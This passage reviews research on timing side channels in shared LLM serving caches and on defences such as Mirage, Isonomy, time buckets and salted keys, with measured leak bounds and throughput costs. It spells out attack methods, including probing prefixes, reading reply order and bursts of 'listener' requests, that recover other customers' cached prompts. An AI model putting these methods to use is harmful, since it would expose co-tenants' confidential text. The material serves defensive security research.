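On a busy server, delayed answers can still arrive sooner than they would with separate caches for each customer. Yan and Zhang simulated 64 customers who shared one sensitive prefix. At 8 requests per second, the median time to first token was 91 milliseconds with Mirage and 88 with separate caches. At 16 per second, it was 542 milliseconds without any defence, 611 with Mirage and 1,858 with separate caches, because recomputing the prefix for every customer had created a long queue.

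Mirage also has a version for semantic caches, where a hit reuses a whole stored answer. A hit saved 70 to 450 milliseconds in the tests. Since an attacker can reword a guess, this version counts different topics instead of different texts. Without a defence, the attacker picked the victim's topic from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. With Mirage, the rate fell to between 4% and 13%, where random guessing would give 10%. The test used only 40 medical topics and simulated response times, so it is weak evidence of how Mirage would perform on a large commercial cache.

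### What a better classifier can detect

Yan and Zhang also tested an attacker who knows how Mirage works and trains a classifier on delayed answers. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it rates a random cache hit as more likely to be a hit than a random miss, so guessing scores 0.5. On the smallest model, an attacker who took 20 measurements of each case scored 0.96 without a defence and 0.53 with Mirage.

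Yan and Zhang convert 0.53 into an advantage of about $2 \times 0.53 - 1 = 0.06$ and estimate that an attacker would need at least 17 delayed probes to learn one bit. This estimate is cautious in one respect, because the score combines 20 measurements and a single probe should reveal less. But the score comes from the smallest model, which has the weakest signal to hide. On the 14-billion-parameter model, classifiers that used the times of all the tokens scored between 0.56 and 0.63, which converts to an advantage of 0.12 to 0.26. Some of this may be chance, since Yan and Zhang replaced any score below 0.5 with its mirror image above 0.5, but 0.06 is still not a safe estimate for larger models.

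A classifier that saw only the gaps between tokens scored 0.90 on the undefended 8-billion-parameter model and 0.53 with Mirage. This drop is hard to explain, because a constant delay leaves every gap unchanged and the gaps should have been as informative as before. Yan and Zhang say that Mirage's target reflects the current load, but the target affects only the size of the delay. Something else may have differed between the two tests, and it is unclear how well Mirage hides the signal in the gaps.

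Their analysis does explain why a small leak in the first-token time should remain. The advantage from that time is at most

$$(1 - q) + \varepsilon_{\text{est}} + p_{\text{slow}}$$

where $q$ is the quantile used for the target, $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error in the estimated distribution of miss times, and $p_{\text{slow}}$ is the share of hits that are ready only after the target. With a 97% quantile, the first term is 0.03. A provider can lower it by choosing a higher quantile, at the price of longer delays.

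In theory, the provider could delay hits less by matching the whole distribution of miss times. When Yan and Zhang tried this, the average delay fell from 35 to 10 milliseconds, but the attacker's score rose from 0.53 to 0.67. The attacker's wrong guesses forced the server to process a whole prompt from scratch, which took longer than a typical recent miss, so some delayed hits still came back too early. Delaying to the high quantile is less sensitive to this error because it delays most misses as well.

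### The free guess

Allowing one undelayed guess is reasonable if the secret is hard to guess. An attacker choosing among 1,000 equally likely possibilities has a 0.1% chance of being right the first time.

Mirage offers little protection when the attacker only wants to confirm a suspicion, such as whether a rival has uploaded a known contract. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) gives the similar example of checking for a prompt about a particular bank account. Sun and Xiao applied Mirage's rules to timing records from their own two-instance service. For the first probe, which Mirage does not delay, they estimated an advantage of 0.241 when cache hits covered 7,168 tokens, meaning an attacker would guess right about 62% of the time. For delayed probes, they found no advantage beyond measurement noise.

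Someone with many accounts also gets many guesses without a delay. Mirage makes anonymous users share a score, so an attacker can't get a new one by opening a new connection, but 1,000 registered accounts still have 1,000 separate scores. EarlyBird's list in Yan and Zhang's tests had only 467 candidates, so 467 accounts could try every one without a delay. However, the attacker could not easily repeat the measurements, because each guess would enter the cache.

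A provider could close this gap by keeping one score per prefix for all users. When Yan and Zhang tried this with honest users who asked different questions, Mirage delayed 93% of the requests. The time to first token rose from 25 to 87 milliseconds, which may be acceptable for a small set of very sensitive documents. In a simulation with separate scores, Mirage delayed none of these requests.

An attacker could wait for the score to fall between guesses, but Yan and Zhang argue that the victim's text would usually leave the cache first. Making 20 guesses at 219-second intervals takes 73 minutes. If a cached text lasts ten minutes on average and leaves at a random time, its chance of surviving that long is about 0.07%. The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time when they assumed that the text stayed in the cache, that the score fell to zero before each guess, and that the attacker's own guesses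 did not enter the cache.

They consider these assumptions unrealistic in combination, which seems right for a prompt that a person sends once. But an application that sends the same confidential instructions all day keeps them in the cache, so the provider can't rely on eviction and would need to set a strict threshold or allow no free guesses.

### When the provider delays everything

Mirage also depends on identifying which prefixes are sensitive. Yan and Zhang's prototype looks for names, medical and legal terms, email addresses and similar patterns. A sensitive prefix that it wrongly labels public gets no protection, however many guesses an attacker makes.

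They recommend that providers treat everything as sensitive by default and exempt only text they know to be public. A mistake then slows responses instead of weakening privacy, since the scoring rule still lets each user's first request through. The size of the slowdown depends on how often people send different continuations of the same prefix and how far the target is above an ordinary response time.

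Sun and Xiao's replay suggests that Mirage would add 1.60 seconds to the average request if it delayed answers under every prefix. Mirage's prediction accounts for the prompt's length but not the current queue, so a request that arrives when the queue is short may still wait almost as long as the slowest recent misses. Yan and Zhang's own test under heavy load added only about 70 milliseconds, but all its sensitive requests shared one prefix, whereas Sun and Xiao used a more varied mix of prompts.

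Fonseca, Brezolin and Nogueira (2026), in *Mitigação de Ataques de Canal Lateral Temporal em Sistemas de Serving*, propose a simpler rule that needs neither labels nor scores. It uses time buckets wide enough to cover the typical hit and miss times, which the server measures when it starts.

The buckets delay misses as well as hits. Fonseca and colleagues point out that if only hits were delayed, they would cluster around artificial release times while misses kept their natural spread, and an attacker could learn to tell them apart. Sun and Xiao's replays support this. They tried three rules that delayed only hits, and none brought the upper bound on the attacker's advantage below 0.124. At some settings, the delayed hits arrived noticeably later than real misses.

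Fonseca and colleagues tested their method against the EarlyBird attack on a model with 3 billion parameters. EarlyBird recovered 390 of 500 tokens without the defence and none with it, although the attacker made 2,400 requests for each token. The researchers did not measure how much longer users waited, test the method with other customers on the server, or vary the width of the buckets, which largely determines the wait.

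Sun and Xiao's replays indicate that overhead on a busy service. The table compares the four-second rules from their earlier test with Mirage and a load-based rule, which also had to keep the upper bound on the advantage at or below 0.10. They ran Mirage with its published settings where available.

| Release rule | Average added delay | 90% of requests wait no more than |
|---|---|---|
| Round up to a multiple of 4 seconds | 2.01 s | 3.15 s |
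| Release 4 seconds after arrival | 1.78 s | 2.94 s |
| Mirage's delay on every prefix | 1.60 s | 2.47 s |
| Wait for the 95.1% quantile at similar load | 0.83 s | 1.48 s |
| Isonomy's prediction for each request | 0.17 s | – |

Knowing the general level of load halves the delay, and predicting each request's timing from the queue ahead of it reduces the delay much further. The first two rules have to allow for the slow responses of the busiest times even when the server is quiet. These figures come from a service with long queues, so a lightly loaded service could use much narrower buckets.

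### Random noise and salted keys

Addagada tested random delay in KVGov, a system whose main defence is a secret salt for each customer. In a simulation where hits took 5 milliseconds and misses 50, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced the success rate of one attack, PromptPeek, from 100% to less than 1%. Another attack, InputSnatch, still succeeded every time, because the simulation let it read directly whether a text was in the cache.

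The first result makes noise look like a much better defence than it is. Addagada counted PromptPeek as successful only if its pattern of times had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the victim's. An attacker could instead set a threshold halfway between 5 and 50 milliseconds. If the noise is normally distributed, a single measurement would give the right answer about 87% of the time, and averaging three independent measurements would raise that to more than 95%.

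The gap was also larger on real hardware. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, Addagada measured 32.8 milliseconds for a hit on 2,119 tokens and 149.6 milliseconds for a miss. With the same noise, a threshold halfway between those times would misclassify fewer than one in 500 attempts. Addagada took the times from the server's counters, so they exclude network delays, which would make a remote attack somewhat harder.

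Addagada also suggests leaving a common template unsalted and adding the salt where customers' prompts begin to differ, so that a salted cache keeps more of its benefit. For a prompt with a 2,000-token template and 119 private tokens, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds, which would keep about 93% of the time saved by full sharing.

This is an estimate for a design that Addagada has not tested. The provider would have to know where the private text begins, and the template would have to be public. As Addagada notes, standing instructions often contain a company's confidential policies, and an attacker could still probe for those. Delaying answers can protect such instructions while letting customers share the cached copy.

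### Services with several instances

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on one GPU at a time. A large service would need to share the scores among all its gateways, because otherwise an attacker who could reach several would get a free guess at each. Yan and Zhang propose a shared database but did not measure how much time it would add.

Choosing the right delay is hard because a hit and a miss may join different queues. Many gateways send a request to an instance that already has its prefix cached, or to the least busy instance if none does. If the gateway predicts the miss time from the queue where the hit ran, it may choose the wrong delay, because a miss might have gone to another instance.

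Sun and Xiao built a defence with this flaw and tested it on two instances. Under steady load, they detected no leak, partly because misses usually went to the same instance as hits. They then repeatedly removed the second instance from service for three seconds and sent probes just as it returned. Misses now went to the idle instance and came back quickly, while hits stayed on the busy one. The upper bound on the attacker's advantage rose to 0.433, compared with 0.116 for measurement noise alone.

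Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage itself in this situation. It would probably have the same problem if it fitted its predictions separately for each instance, as they did in their replay. Using the slowest instance's target everywhere would hide the difference but add still more delay. To keep the delay short, the gateway has to determine which instance would have handled a miss and how long the request would have waited there.

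## Scheduling each request as if its cache hits had been misses

Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao built on the serving engine vLLM, releases each cache hit at the time the same request would have been ready if it had missed. To do this, its gateway works out which instance would have handled the miss and how long the work would have taken there. Researchers had tested earlier defences on one instance at a time, where the gateway doesn't have to choose between instances.

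### How routing reveals a hit

A gateway that routes by cache contents has to weigh the work a stored prefix would save against the length of the queue. NVIDIA's *Routing Concepts*, which documents the company's Dynamo serving software, gives the rule as a cost for each instance. If cached text gets full credit and the terms for answers in progress are left out, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = \max(0,\ \text{queued tokens} + \text{prompt tokens} - \text{cached tokens})$$

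The gateway sends the request to the instance with the lowest routing score. Suppose a prompt has 8,000 tokens and a busy instance may have the first 7,168 in its cache.

| | Busy instance | Quiet instance |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens already queued | 4,800 | 800 |
| Cost if the busy instance holds the prefix | 5,632 | 8,800 |
| Cost if neither holds it | 12,800 | 8,800 |

A hit goes to the busy instance and a miss to the quiet one. At the L40S's speed of 2,048 tokens per 156 milliseconds, the hit is ready after about 0.43 seconds and the miss after 0.67. A defence based only on the busy instance would hold the hit until 0.98 seconds, when a miss would have been ready there. The hit would then arrive about 0.3 seconds later than a real miss, and an attacker could recognise it by the delay.

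Some gateways favour the cache even more strongly. *Sticky Until Saturated* (Mitra, Gharaibeh and colleagues) describes the default router of llm-d, an open-source serving system. The router keeps a request on an instance that has most of its prompt cached unless the queue there exceeds a set limit, about 14 seconds of prefill in the paper's tests. Google Cloud Vertex AI, Red Hat and Mistral use this router in production. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says that two requests can share cached text only if they reach the same machine, and that developers can set a cache key to make this more likely.

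A provider could close this leak by ignoring the cache when it chooses an instance, but would lose much of the reuse. If the gateway picks among $N$ instances at random, a prefix stored on one of them helps the next request only $1/N$ of the time, as Sun and Xiao point out in *Where the Savings Go*. On workloads with long prompts, Mitra and colleagues measured two to three times as much throughput with their router as with one that sent requests to each instance in turn.

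The leak is hard to detect under steady load. In Sun and Xiao's test of *CacheSolidarity*, the gateway sent 98% of correct guesses and 73% of wrong ones to the victim's instance, yet the attacker could not detect the difference. It became obvious when a second instance rejoined the service. In that situation, a defence that ignored routing had an upper bound of 0.433. In two further runs, the advantage was 0.061 for probes sent 0.2 seconds before the second instance returned and 0.393 for probes sent as it returned. Both runs used the same defence, so the choice of instance must account for most of the leak.

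### The miss twin

Isonomy assigns each request to a sharing group. By default the group contains only that request, but a customer can give several requests in an account the same group name, for example all the turns of a conversation. A cache hit is visible, and keeps its speed, if the request's own group stored the text. Isonomy hides hits on text that only other groups stored. This protects groups from each other even when they belong to the same account.

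A request's miss twin is the same request, arriving at the same moment among the same traffic, except that its hidden cache hits are misses. A request without hidden hits is its own twin. Isonomy is designed to give every request the same time to first token as its twin.

The gateway chooses the twin's instance by its usual routing rule, but counts only the cached text that the request's group can see. The choice doesn't depend on whether a hidden hit exists, so it reveals nothing. Sun and Xiao prove that, under this rule, if the release times on each possible instance give an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$, so do the release times of the whole cluster.

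The gateway needs an accurate record of what every instance has stored. llm-d's *Prefix-Cache Aware Routing* describes two kinds of index. The low-overhead index is based on the assumption that an instance still holds whatever the gateway recently sent it. The instances update the exact index whenever they store or discard text. Isonomy's gateway keeps an exact record and a separate view for each sharing group.

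The request may run on the instance that holds its prefix, while the twin's instance determines when the answer is sent. If the request had to run on the twin's instance, much of the cache would go unused. When every request was isolated, hits on other instances supplied 34% to 37% of the reused tokens with two instances, 61% with four and 78% with eight.

Usage reports and bills also count hidden cache hits as misses, because a discount for cached tokens would reveal a hit without any timing measurements. Customers therefore get neither faster responses nor a discount from hidden hits.

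### Prediction mode

Isonomy can find the twin's finishing time by predicting it or by running the twin's schedule. In prediction mode, the GPUs process requests as they would without a defence, and the gateway calculates when to release each first token.

Suppose an instance has a budget of 2,048 tokens per step. Request A is first in the queue and needs 1,048 tokens. Request X is next, with a prompt of 5,096 tokens, of which 4,096 are a hidden hit. As a miss, X would get 1,000 tokens in the first step and 2,048 in each of the next two, so its first token would be ready at the end of step 3. With the hit, X needs only its last 1,000 tokens processed, so its first token is ready at the end of step 1. The gateway then has to hold that token for as long as steps 2 and 3 would have taken with X's other 4,096 tokens in them, although the instance never runs those steps with that load.

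The scheduler is predictable enough for the gateway to reconstruct those steps from the queue. Sun and Xiao could check the reconstruction for misses, where the gateway identified the request's first step correctly 98.5% to 98.9% of the time and placed it one step early otherwise.

The gateway then estimates how long each step would take. If a step contains $N$ tokens in all, and chunk $i$ has $n_i$ tokens that lie, on average, $p_i$ tokens into their prompt, the estimate is

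$$d = a_0 + a_1 N + a_2 \sum_i p_i\,n_i$$

The first term is a fixed overhead, and the second covers work that is the same for every token. The third covers attention, which relates each token to all the text before it. A chunk of 2,048 tokens that starts 8,192 tokens into a prompt adds nine times as much to the third term as one at the beginning, because its tokens are on average 9,216 tokens into the prompt instead of 1,024.

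Sun and Xiao fitted the three constants $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ to measurements from their GPUs. Over 65,876 steps, the errors had a standard deviation of 3.34 milliseconds. A running correction for each instance reduced this to between 2.2 and 2.4 milliseconds. Adding up the twin's step times gives its predicted ready time, $B$.

### A random gate

Isonomy holds hits and misses alike behind a gate at $B + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a random offset. A token that is ready before the gate leaves at the gate, and one that is ready later leaves immediately. Releasing every hit exactly at $B$ would make hits distinguishable, because real misses are sometimes early and sometimes late. The gateway could imitate that spread by matching quantiles, but a bias of a few milliseconds in $B$ would then be detectable.

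Let $F(r)$ be the share of misses that are ready no more than $r$ milliseconds after $B$. The gateway draws $\gamma$ between the median of these errors and their $1-\varepsilon$ quantile, so that the probability of an offset of at most $r$ is

$$G(r) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - F(r)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 2% of the draws fall exactly on the median, half fall at or below the 98% quantile, and all fall at or below the 99% quantile. The gate is therefore usually late enough to cover all but the slowest misses.

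This formula makes the leak easy to calculate. Suppose every hit is ready before the earliest possible gate. A hit then always leaves at the gate, so the probability that it has left by $B + r$ is $G(r)$. A miss has left by then only if the gate has opened and the miss is ready, which has probability $F(r)G(r)$. The difference is

$$G(r) - F(r)G(r) = \bigl(1 - F(r)\bigr)\,G(r) = \varepsilon$$

at every point in the gate's range. Because the difference is constant, hits and misses are equally likely to leave in any interval inside the range. Hits have an extra probability of $\varepsilon$ at the earliest gate time, and misses have an extra $\varepsilon$ after the latest one. The attacker's advantage is therefore exactly $\varepsilon$.

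A fixed gate at the 99% quantile would leak the same amount, but the random gate held requests for 12% to 17% less time in Sun and Xiao's runs. Neither gate requires an estimate of how long cache hits take.

The proof requires a good estimate of $F$ and hits that are ready in time. Isonomy estimates $F$ from up to 400 recent cache misses of similar length and predicted time. A short hit may not save enough time to be ready by the gate, so a weaker guarantee applies. The advantage is then at most the probability that the hit and its twin are ready at different times and the later one is not ready by the gate.

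Hits on another instance are a greater risk, because that instance has its own queue. Without a defence, 9% to 38% of them were ready later than their twins were predicted to be. The gateway moves a request to another instance only if the hidden prefix is at least 1,024 tokens long and the hit is predicted to finish before the twin by a margin that allows for error in both predictions. Otherwise it runs the request as a miss on the twin's instance. With this check, 0.4% to 0.6% of test hits both came from another instance and were more than 20 milliseconds late.

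### Execution mode

Execution mode reserves the positions in each step that the cache hit would have skipped. The scheduler fills them with tokens from other requests' prompts, or with dummy tokens when there aren't enough. X's remaining tokens then run in the same step as they would on a miss.

The table continues the earlier example. Requests C (2,048 tokens) and B (4,500 tokens) are waiting behind X. Each entry is the number of tokens processed.

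| Step | X misses | X hits, no defence | X hits, execution mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1,048, X 1,000 | A 1,048, X 1,000; **X ready** | A 1,048, B 1,000 in the slot |
| 2 | X 2,048 | C 2,048 | B 2,048 in the slot |
| 3 | X 2,048; **X ready** | B 2,048 | B 1,048 in the slot, X 1,000; **X ready** |
| 4 | C 2,048 | B 2,048 | C 2,048 |
| 5 | B 2,048 | B 404 | B 404 |
| 6 | B 2,048 | – | – |
| 7 | B 404 | – | – |

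X is ready at the end of step 3 whether it hits or misses. On a hit, the GPU finishes everything in five steps instead of seven, and B finishes two steps earlier than it would if X had missed. This is safe only if customers can't detect one another's load, which is an assumption of both modes.

B can fill the slot because it has not started, has enough tokens to fill the whole slot, and is separated from X by at least one full step of other work. Because of that gap, moving B forward does not change which requests share X's last step. B must also start at the same depth in its prompt as the slot does in X's, since deeper tokens take longer. When every request is isolated, the slot starts at the first token, so B must compute its prompt from the beginning even if some of it is in the cache.

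The guarantee compares three times. Let $Y_h$ be when the hit is ready, $\tilde{Y}$ the end of the step that holds the twin's last tokens, and $Y_m$ when a real miss would be ready. The gateway releases the hit at the later of $Y_h$ and $\tilde{Y}$, and the advantage is at most

$$\Pr[Y_h > \tilde{Y}] + \mathrm{TV}(\tilde{Y}, Y_m)$$

On one instance, the first term is zero if the slot works as designed, because the hit's last tokens run in the twin's final step. The second term measures how much the timing of the substituted steps differs from that of the originals. If the difference is 1 millisecond and a miss's timing has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the second term is about 0.02.

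When the cache hit is on a different instance from the twin, the twin's instance has to reserve a slot for the whole prompt. The gateway puts the request at the front of the queue on the instance that stores its prefix, and uses the hit only if it should be ready at least half a second before the twin. Of 22,513 such hits, 14 were late.

### What the probes detected

Sun and Xiao tested both modes with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, running each instance on one L40S GPU. The victim sent a prefix of 2,048 or 7,168 tokens, and the attacker sent one probe 0.2 seconds after the victim received its first token. In half of the trials, chosen at random, the victim had sent a different prefix. Four ordinary requests accompanied each trial, and every request had its own sharing group. The table gives the 95% upper bounds on the attacker's advantage.

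| Defence | Tokens in the hit | 2 instances | 4 instances | 8 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,048 | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.022 |
| None | 7,168 | 0.249 | 0.216 | 0.186 |
| Prediction mode | 2,048 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Prediction mode | 7,168 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| Execution mode | 2,048 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Execution mode | 7,168 | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.027 |

All twelve bounds for Isonomy were within the range that measurement noise alone would produce. The results for longer hits are more convincing, because shorter hits were hard to detect even without a defence. Prediction mode also passed the test with the rejoining instance, where its bound was 0.074.

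An attacker might do better by correcting for changes in load. When Sun and Xiao compared each probe with others sent within the same 30 seconds, the bound for long hits rose to 0.446 without a defence but stayed at about 0.02 with either mode. Against a hypothetical observer who knew each request's predicted time $B$, the gate kept the bound at 0.025 or below while delaying misses by 15 milliseconds on average. In a replay, matching quantiles by delaying only hits gave a bound of 0.071, so the short delay to misses improved protection.

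These tests can't exclude a small leak that adds up over many measurements. Sun and Xiao estimated that an attacker would need between 48 and 865 fresh probes to reach an advantage of 0.5, assuming the remaining time difference were a simple shift and as large as their data allowed. An attacker normally gets only one useful probe per instance before the text leaves the cache.

### Throughput and waiting time

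Sun and Xiao measured throughput on two instances with three workloads. Two of the workloads came from their test of separate caches. The session workload has 40,000 mostly conversational requests averaging 3,680 tokens, and the other has more shared documents. The third workload came from Mooncake, a public trace of chatbot traffic with less reuse and no account labels. The table gives each scheme's throughput as a fraction of throughput under unprotected sharing.

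| Scheme | Sessions | Shared documents | Mooncake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| Separate cache for each account | 0.945 | 0.802 | – |
| Isonomy, execution mode | 0.477 | 0.512 | 0.750 |
| No reuse between requests | 0.381 | 0.434 | 0.720 |

Prediction mode isolates every request but handles more traffic than separate caches for each account. It loses about 2% of throughput, mainly because the gateway does not use some cache hits on other instances and computes those prompts in full.

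Execution mode takes much more compute because the queue often has no suitable requests. On the session workload, 21% of all tokens the GPUs computed were useful work in slots, 18% were dummies, and 6% belonged to twins that the GPUs ran in full for hits on another instance.

The main drawback of prediction mode is delay. On the session workload, it held hits for an average of 0.34 seconds and misses for 0.019 seconds. At light load, the 90th-percentile time to first token rose by 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. A service that promised to deliver 90% of its first tokens within half a second therefore could not use this mode on either of the first two workloads.

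Goodput recovers with looser limits. On the session workload, prediction mode kept 93% to 98% of unprotected goodput at limits of 1.25 seconds and above. On the workload with shared documents, it kept 89% to 97% at limits of 1 second and above, and had higher goodput than separate account caches at every limit from 0.75 seconds up.

Most of the wait comes from the strict default, which treats a customer's own previous message as someone else's text. If each conversation is a sharing group, hits on its earlier turns become visible and need no delay. This setting also makes execution mode viable. In one run on the session workload, its throughput was 1.015 times that of unprotected sharing, because only 3.2% of the tokens were dummies or repeated work. For applications with long conversations, grouping by conversation seems better unless the turns must be kept apart from each other.

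### The ceiling on execution mode

Even if requests are always available to fill its slots, execution mode can't recover all the computation that a cache saves. Let $H$ be the share of prompt tokens that an earlier request has already computed. With unlimited storage and ideal routing, full sharing computes $1-H$ of the prompt tokens, so its throughput is $1/(1-H)$ times that of a service with no reuse.

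Suppose ordinary requests in execution mode have 1,000 prompt tokens in total. Cache hits free $1{,}000H$ positions, which other requests fill. Those requests have to compute every token, including any they could have taken from the cache, so the freed positions serve only $1{,}000H$ more prompt tokens. The GPUs compute 1,000 tokens and serve $1{,}000(1+H)$, so execution mode can multiply throughput by at most $1+H$. If half of all tokens are reusable, full sharing could double throughput, while execution mode could raise it by at most half.

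The difference matters more in larger clusters, where more prompts share text. Extrapolating from simulations, Sun and Xiao estimated $H$ at 0.76 for 4,096 instances with unlimited cache storage. Prediction mode reached 1.77 to 1.87 times the throughput of no reuse, and execution mode 1.32 to 1.34 times. Unprotected sharing reached only 2.08 to 2.17 times, far below its ideal of about 4, because the gateway often chose a less busy instance over the one with the longest stored prefix.

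Execution mode needs no model of step times to set its releases. It also works better when queues are long, because the scheduler has more requests to choose from.

### When step time depends on content

Both modes rely on two steps with the same number of tokens at the same depths taking about the same time. This does not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The work in a step therefore depends on what the tokens are.

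One reason is that the GPU must load the weights of every expert that any token in the batch uses. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) reports that during decode with moderate batches, a layer's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of different experts in use. Another reason is that large services spread the experts over many GPUs, and every GPU has to wait for the busiest one. *PROBE* (2026) describes how related text in a long prompt sends many tokens to the same few experts during prefill, which delays the first output token.

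These differences can be large. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (2026) reports that during decode with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 128 experts, the average GPU had 42% as much work as the busiest one when the experts were spread over 16 GPUs, and 24% when they were spread over 64. The differences are also hard to predict, because the popular experts change between subjects such as science and coding and even from one batch to the next, according to *UltraEP* (2026). In *MoEcho* (2025), an attacker running on the same processor as the model used this variation to infer how many tokens each expert had received, since an expert's running time is proportional to that number.

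When Sun and Xiao ran Isonomy's execution mode unchanged on the same Qwen model, it gave little protection. With two requests in flight, the attacker's advantage was 0.68 to 0.80, compared with 0.84 for unprotected sharing. The tokens in the slot used different experts from the prefix they replaced, so the steps took a different amount of time.

They tried three fixes:

- Execution mode can fill the slot with the skipped prefix itself, which uses the right experts but gives up the GPU time that the hit would have saved.
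- Execution mode can hold each answer until the slowest of several twins would be ready, one for each type of content.
- Prediction mode can use the slowest step times it has seen for the prompt's own type of content.

With any of these, the upper bounds stayed within measurement noise and never exceeded 0.094. But the prefixes came from only three types (natural text, code and a single repeated token), and each instance used one GPU. An attacker could look for text that is unusually slow or fast within its type. Spreading the experts over many GPUs would add the imbalance that this test avoided. Sun and Xiao give no throughput figures for the fixes, so the throughput a large mixture-of-experts service would lose by adopting them is unknown.

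### Bigger models and the rest of the answer

The main security results cover one small model on at most eight real instances. Sun and Xiao also ran Qwen3-32B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, on two instances with two A100 GPUs each. Both modes stayed within noise, but each was run only once. Prediction mode kept 98.9% of unprotected throughput after recalibration for the new GPUs. Execution mode kept 70% and needed no recalibration. Models that span several servers remain untested.

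The only evidence for larger clusters is on throughput. Prediction mode kept about 96% of throughput with 16 and 32 emulated instances, which used a timed delay in place of the model's computation. With 32 instances, the gateway used 3.8 milliseconds of processor time per request, so a much larger service would have to divide the work among several gateways.

The design also requires separate GPUs for prefill and decode. Yan and Zhang's Mirage has to delay every token of an answer, but Isonomy doesn't start decode until it releases the first token. The decode GPUs store no prefixes and admit each request after a delay that depends only on the length of its prompt. In a test with one prefill and one decode instance, classifiers with access to the times of all tokens had upper bounds of at most 0.067 in prediction mode and 0.092 in execution mode. A provider that runs both stages on the same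 GPUs would need a different design for the later tokens.

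## Hiding one customer's work from others in the same batch

Isonomy prevents a cache hit from showing in the timing of the request that hit the cache, but hits and long prompts also affect when other requests are answered, and sometimes in what order. A co-tenant testing a guess about cached text can send several requests at once and look for these effects in the ones that do not contain the guess.

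### The order of replies

*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on servers that prioritise requests with the longest cached prefix. The attacker sends 20 guesses together, with 20 dummy requests before them and 20 after. The server processes the correct guess ahead of the dummies, so its reply comes back out of order.

Serving requests in order of arrival removes this signal, so the attacker has to rely on the time to first token. All ten schedulers that Sun and Xiao examined already do this by default, so most providers would lose nothing. As a compromise, Song and colleagues suggest giving a request priority only if it matches a minimum number of cached tokens. They tried minimums of up to four tokens for cache sharing, and their timing attack still recovered a notable share of the text, so a useful minimum would have to be much higher.

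Yan and Zhang keep the priority rule and shuffle the replies. Once Mirage has started delaying answers under a protected prefix, its gateway also holds the current replies under that prefix until no new reply has joined for a short interval, or until a maximum wait has passed. It then releases each reply after a separate random delay, so the correct guess in a group of 20 is equally likely to appear in any position. With up to 16 requests running at once, the attack based on reply order failed for all 120 targets.

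The barrier does not cover an account's first guess, which Mirage lets through at full speed, so someone with 20 registered accounts could send one guess from each and still read the order. It also does not cover requests outside the protected prefix, which an attacker can use too.

### How a hit moves the queue

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao show that a queue served in order of arrival has a leak of its own. The scheduler never idles while work is waiting, so if a cache hit removes 1,024 tokens of work, every request behind it has 1,024 fewer tokens of work to wait for.

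On an idle server, an attacker can use four requests to find out whether a text is in the cache. Suppose the server processes 2,048 tokens per step and the text is 1,024 tokens long. The attacker sends 4,096 tokens of random filler, then the guessed text followed by 48 random tokens, then two "listeners", which are requests of 2,000 and 2,048 random tokens that each ask for one token of output.

| Step | Guess is in the cache | Guess is not in the cache |
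|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filler 2,048 | Filler 2,048 |
| 2 | Filler 2,048 | Filler 2,048 |
| 3 | Guess 48, listener A 2,000; **A ready** | Guess 1,072, listener A 976 |
| 4 | Listener B 2,048; **B ready** | Listener A 1,024, listener B 1,024; **A ready** |
| 5 | – | Listener B 1,024; **B ready** |

In the experiment, listener A's reply came about 153 milliseconds after the filler's when the guess was in the cache and 304 to 309 milliseconds after it otherwise. A single attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.985, even when the hit covered only 16 tokens. In a similar test with eight listeners, the guess's own time to first token gave an advantage of 0.07 for a hit that short. The difference arises because the listeners' lengths make a listener's reply arrive a whole step earlier even when the saving is tiny.

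A cache hit also speeds up answers already in decode if they share steps or a GPU with prefill, so their timing can reveal the hit. When Sun and Xiao sent a guess while 16 answers were streaming, a hit on 256 to 4,096 tokens made the next six tokens of those answers arrive 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner than a miss did.

### Reading the queue on a busy server

On a busy server, other customers' requests make absolute times unreliable, so the attacker looks for the boundaries between steps. They send a group of short listeners, the guess, and a second group of listeners in one burst. Listeners that finish in the same step get their replies together, so the attacker can tell how many of their own tokens each step held. The attacker can use the first group to predict where the next boundary should fall if the guess is a hit. A miss adds tokens ahead of the second group, which moves the boundary.

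This takes 20 requests for a 4,096-token text, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256 tokens. The main risk for the attacker is that somebody else's request arrives in the middle of the burst. If other requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, a burst lasting $w$ seconds stays undisturbed with probability

$$e^{-\lambda w}$$

When other requests arrive at 2.27 per second, about half of the test server's capacity, a 98-millisecond burst stays undisturbed 80% of the time. Sending the burst's requests that fast requires a high rate limit or several accounts.

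Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of Azure's traffic as the background load. The table shows the attacker's advantage from one attempt when the system is at half of capacity. Under cache-aware routing, the attacker first works out which of their own requests share an instance, then sends a burst to each instance.

| Set-up | 1,024-token text | 4,096-token text |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
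| Two instances, cache-aware routing | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Four instances, cache-aware routing | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Two instances in turn, a guess to each | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Four instances in turn, a guess to each | 0.34 | 0.74 |

On one instance running at a quarter or half of capacity, the time to first token of the guess itself gave the attacker an advantage of at most 0.19 for the 1,024-token text. The attacker therefore learned more from the listeners than from the response to the guess, which is what earlier defences try to disguise.

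In a more realistic test, a victim asked questions through a program that looks up Wikipedia passages and adds them to the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had to identify which of four passages the program ranked first. They were right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

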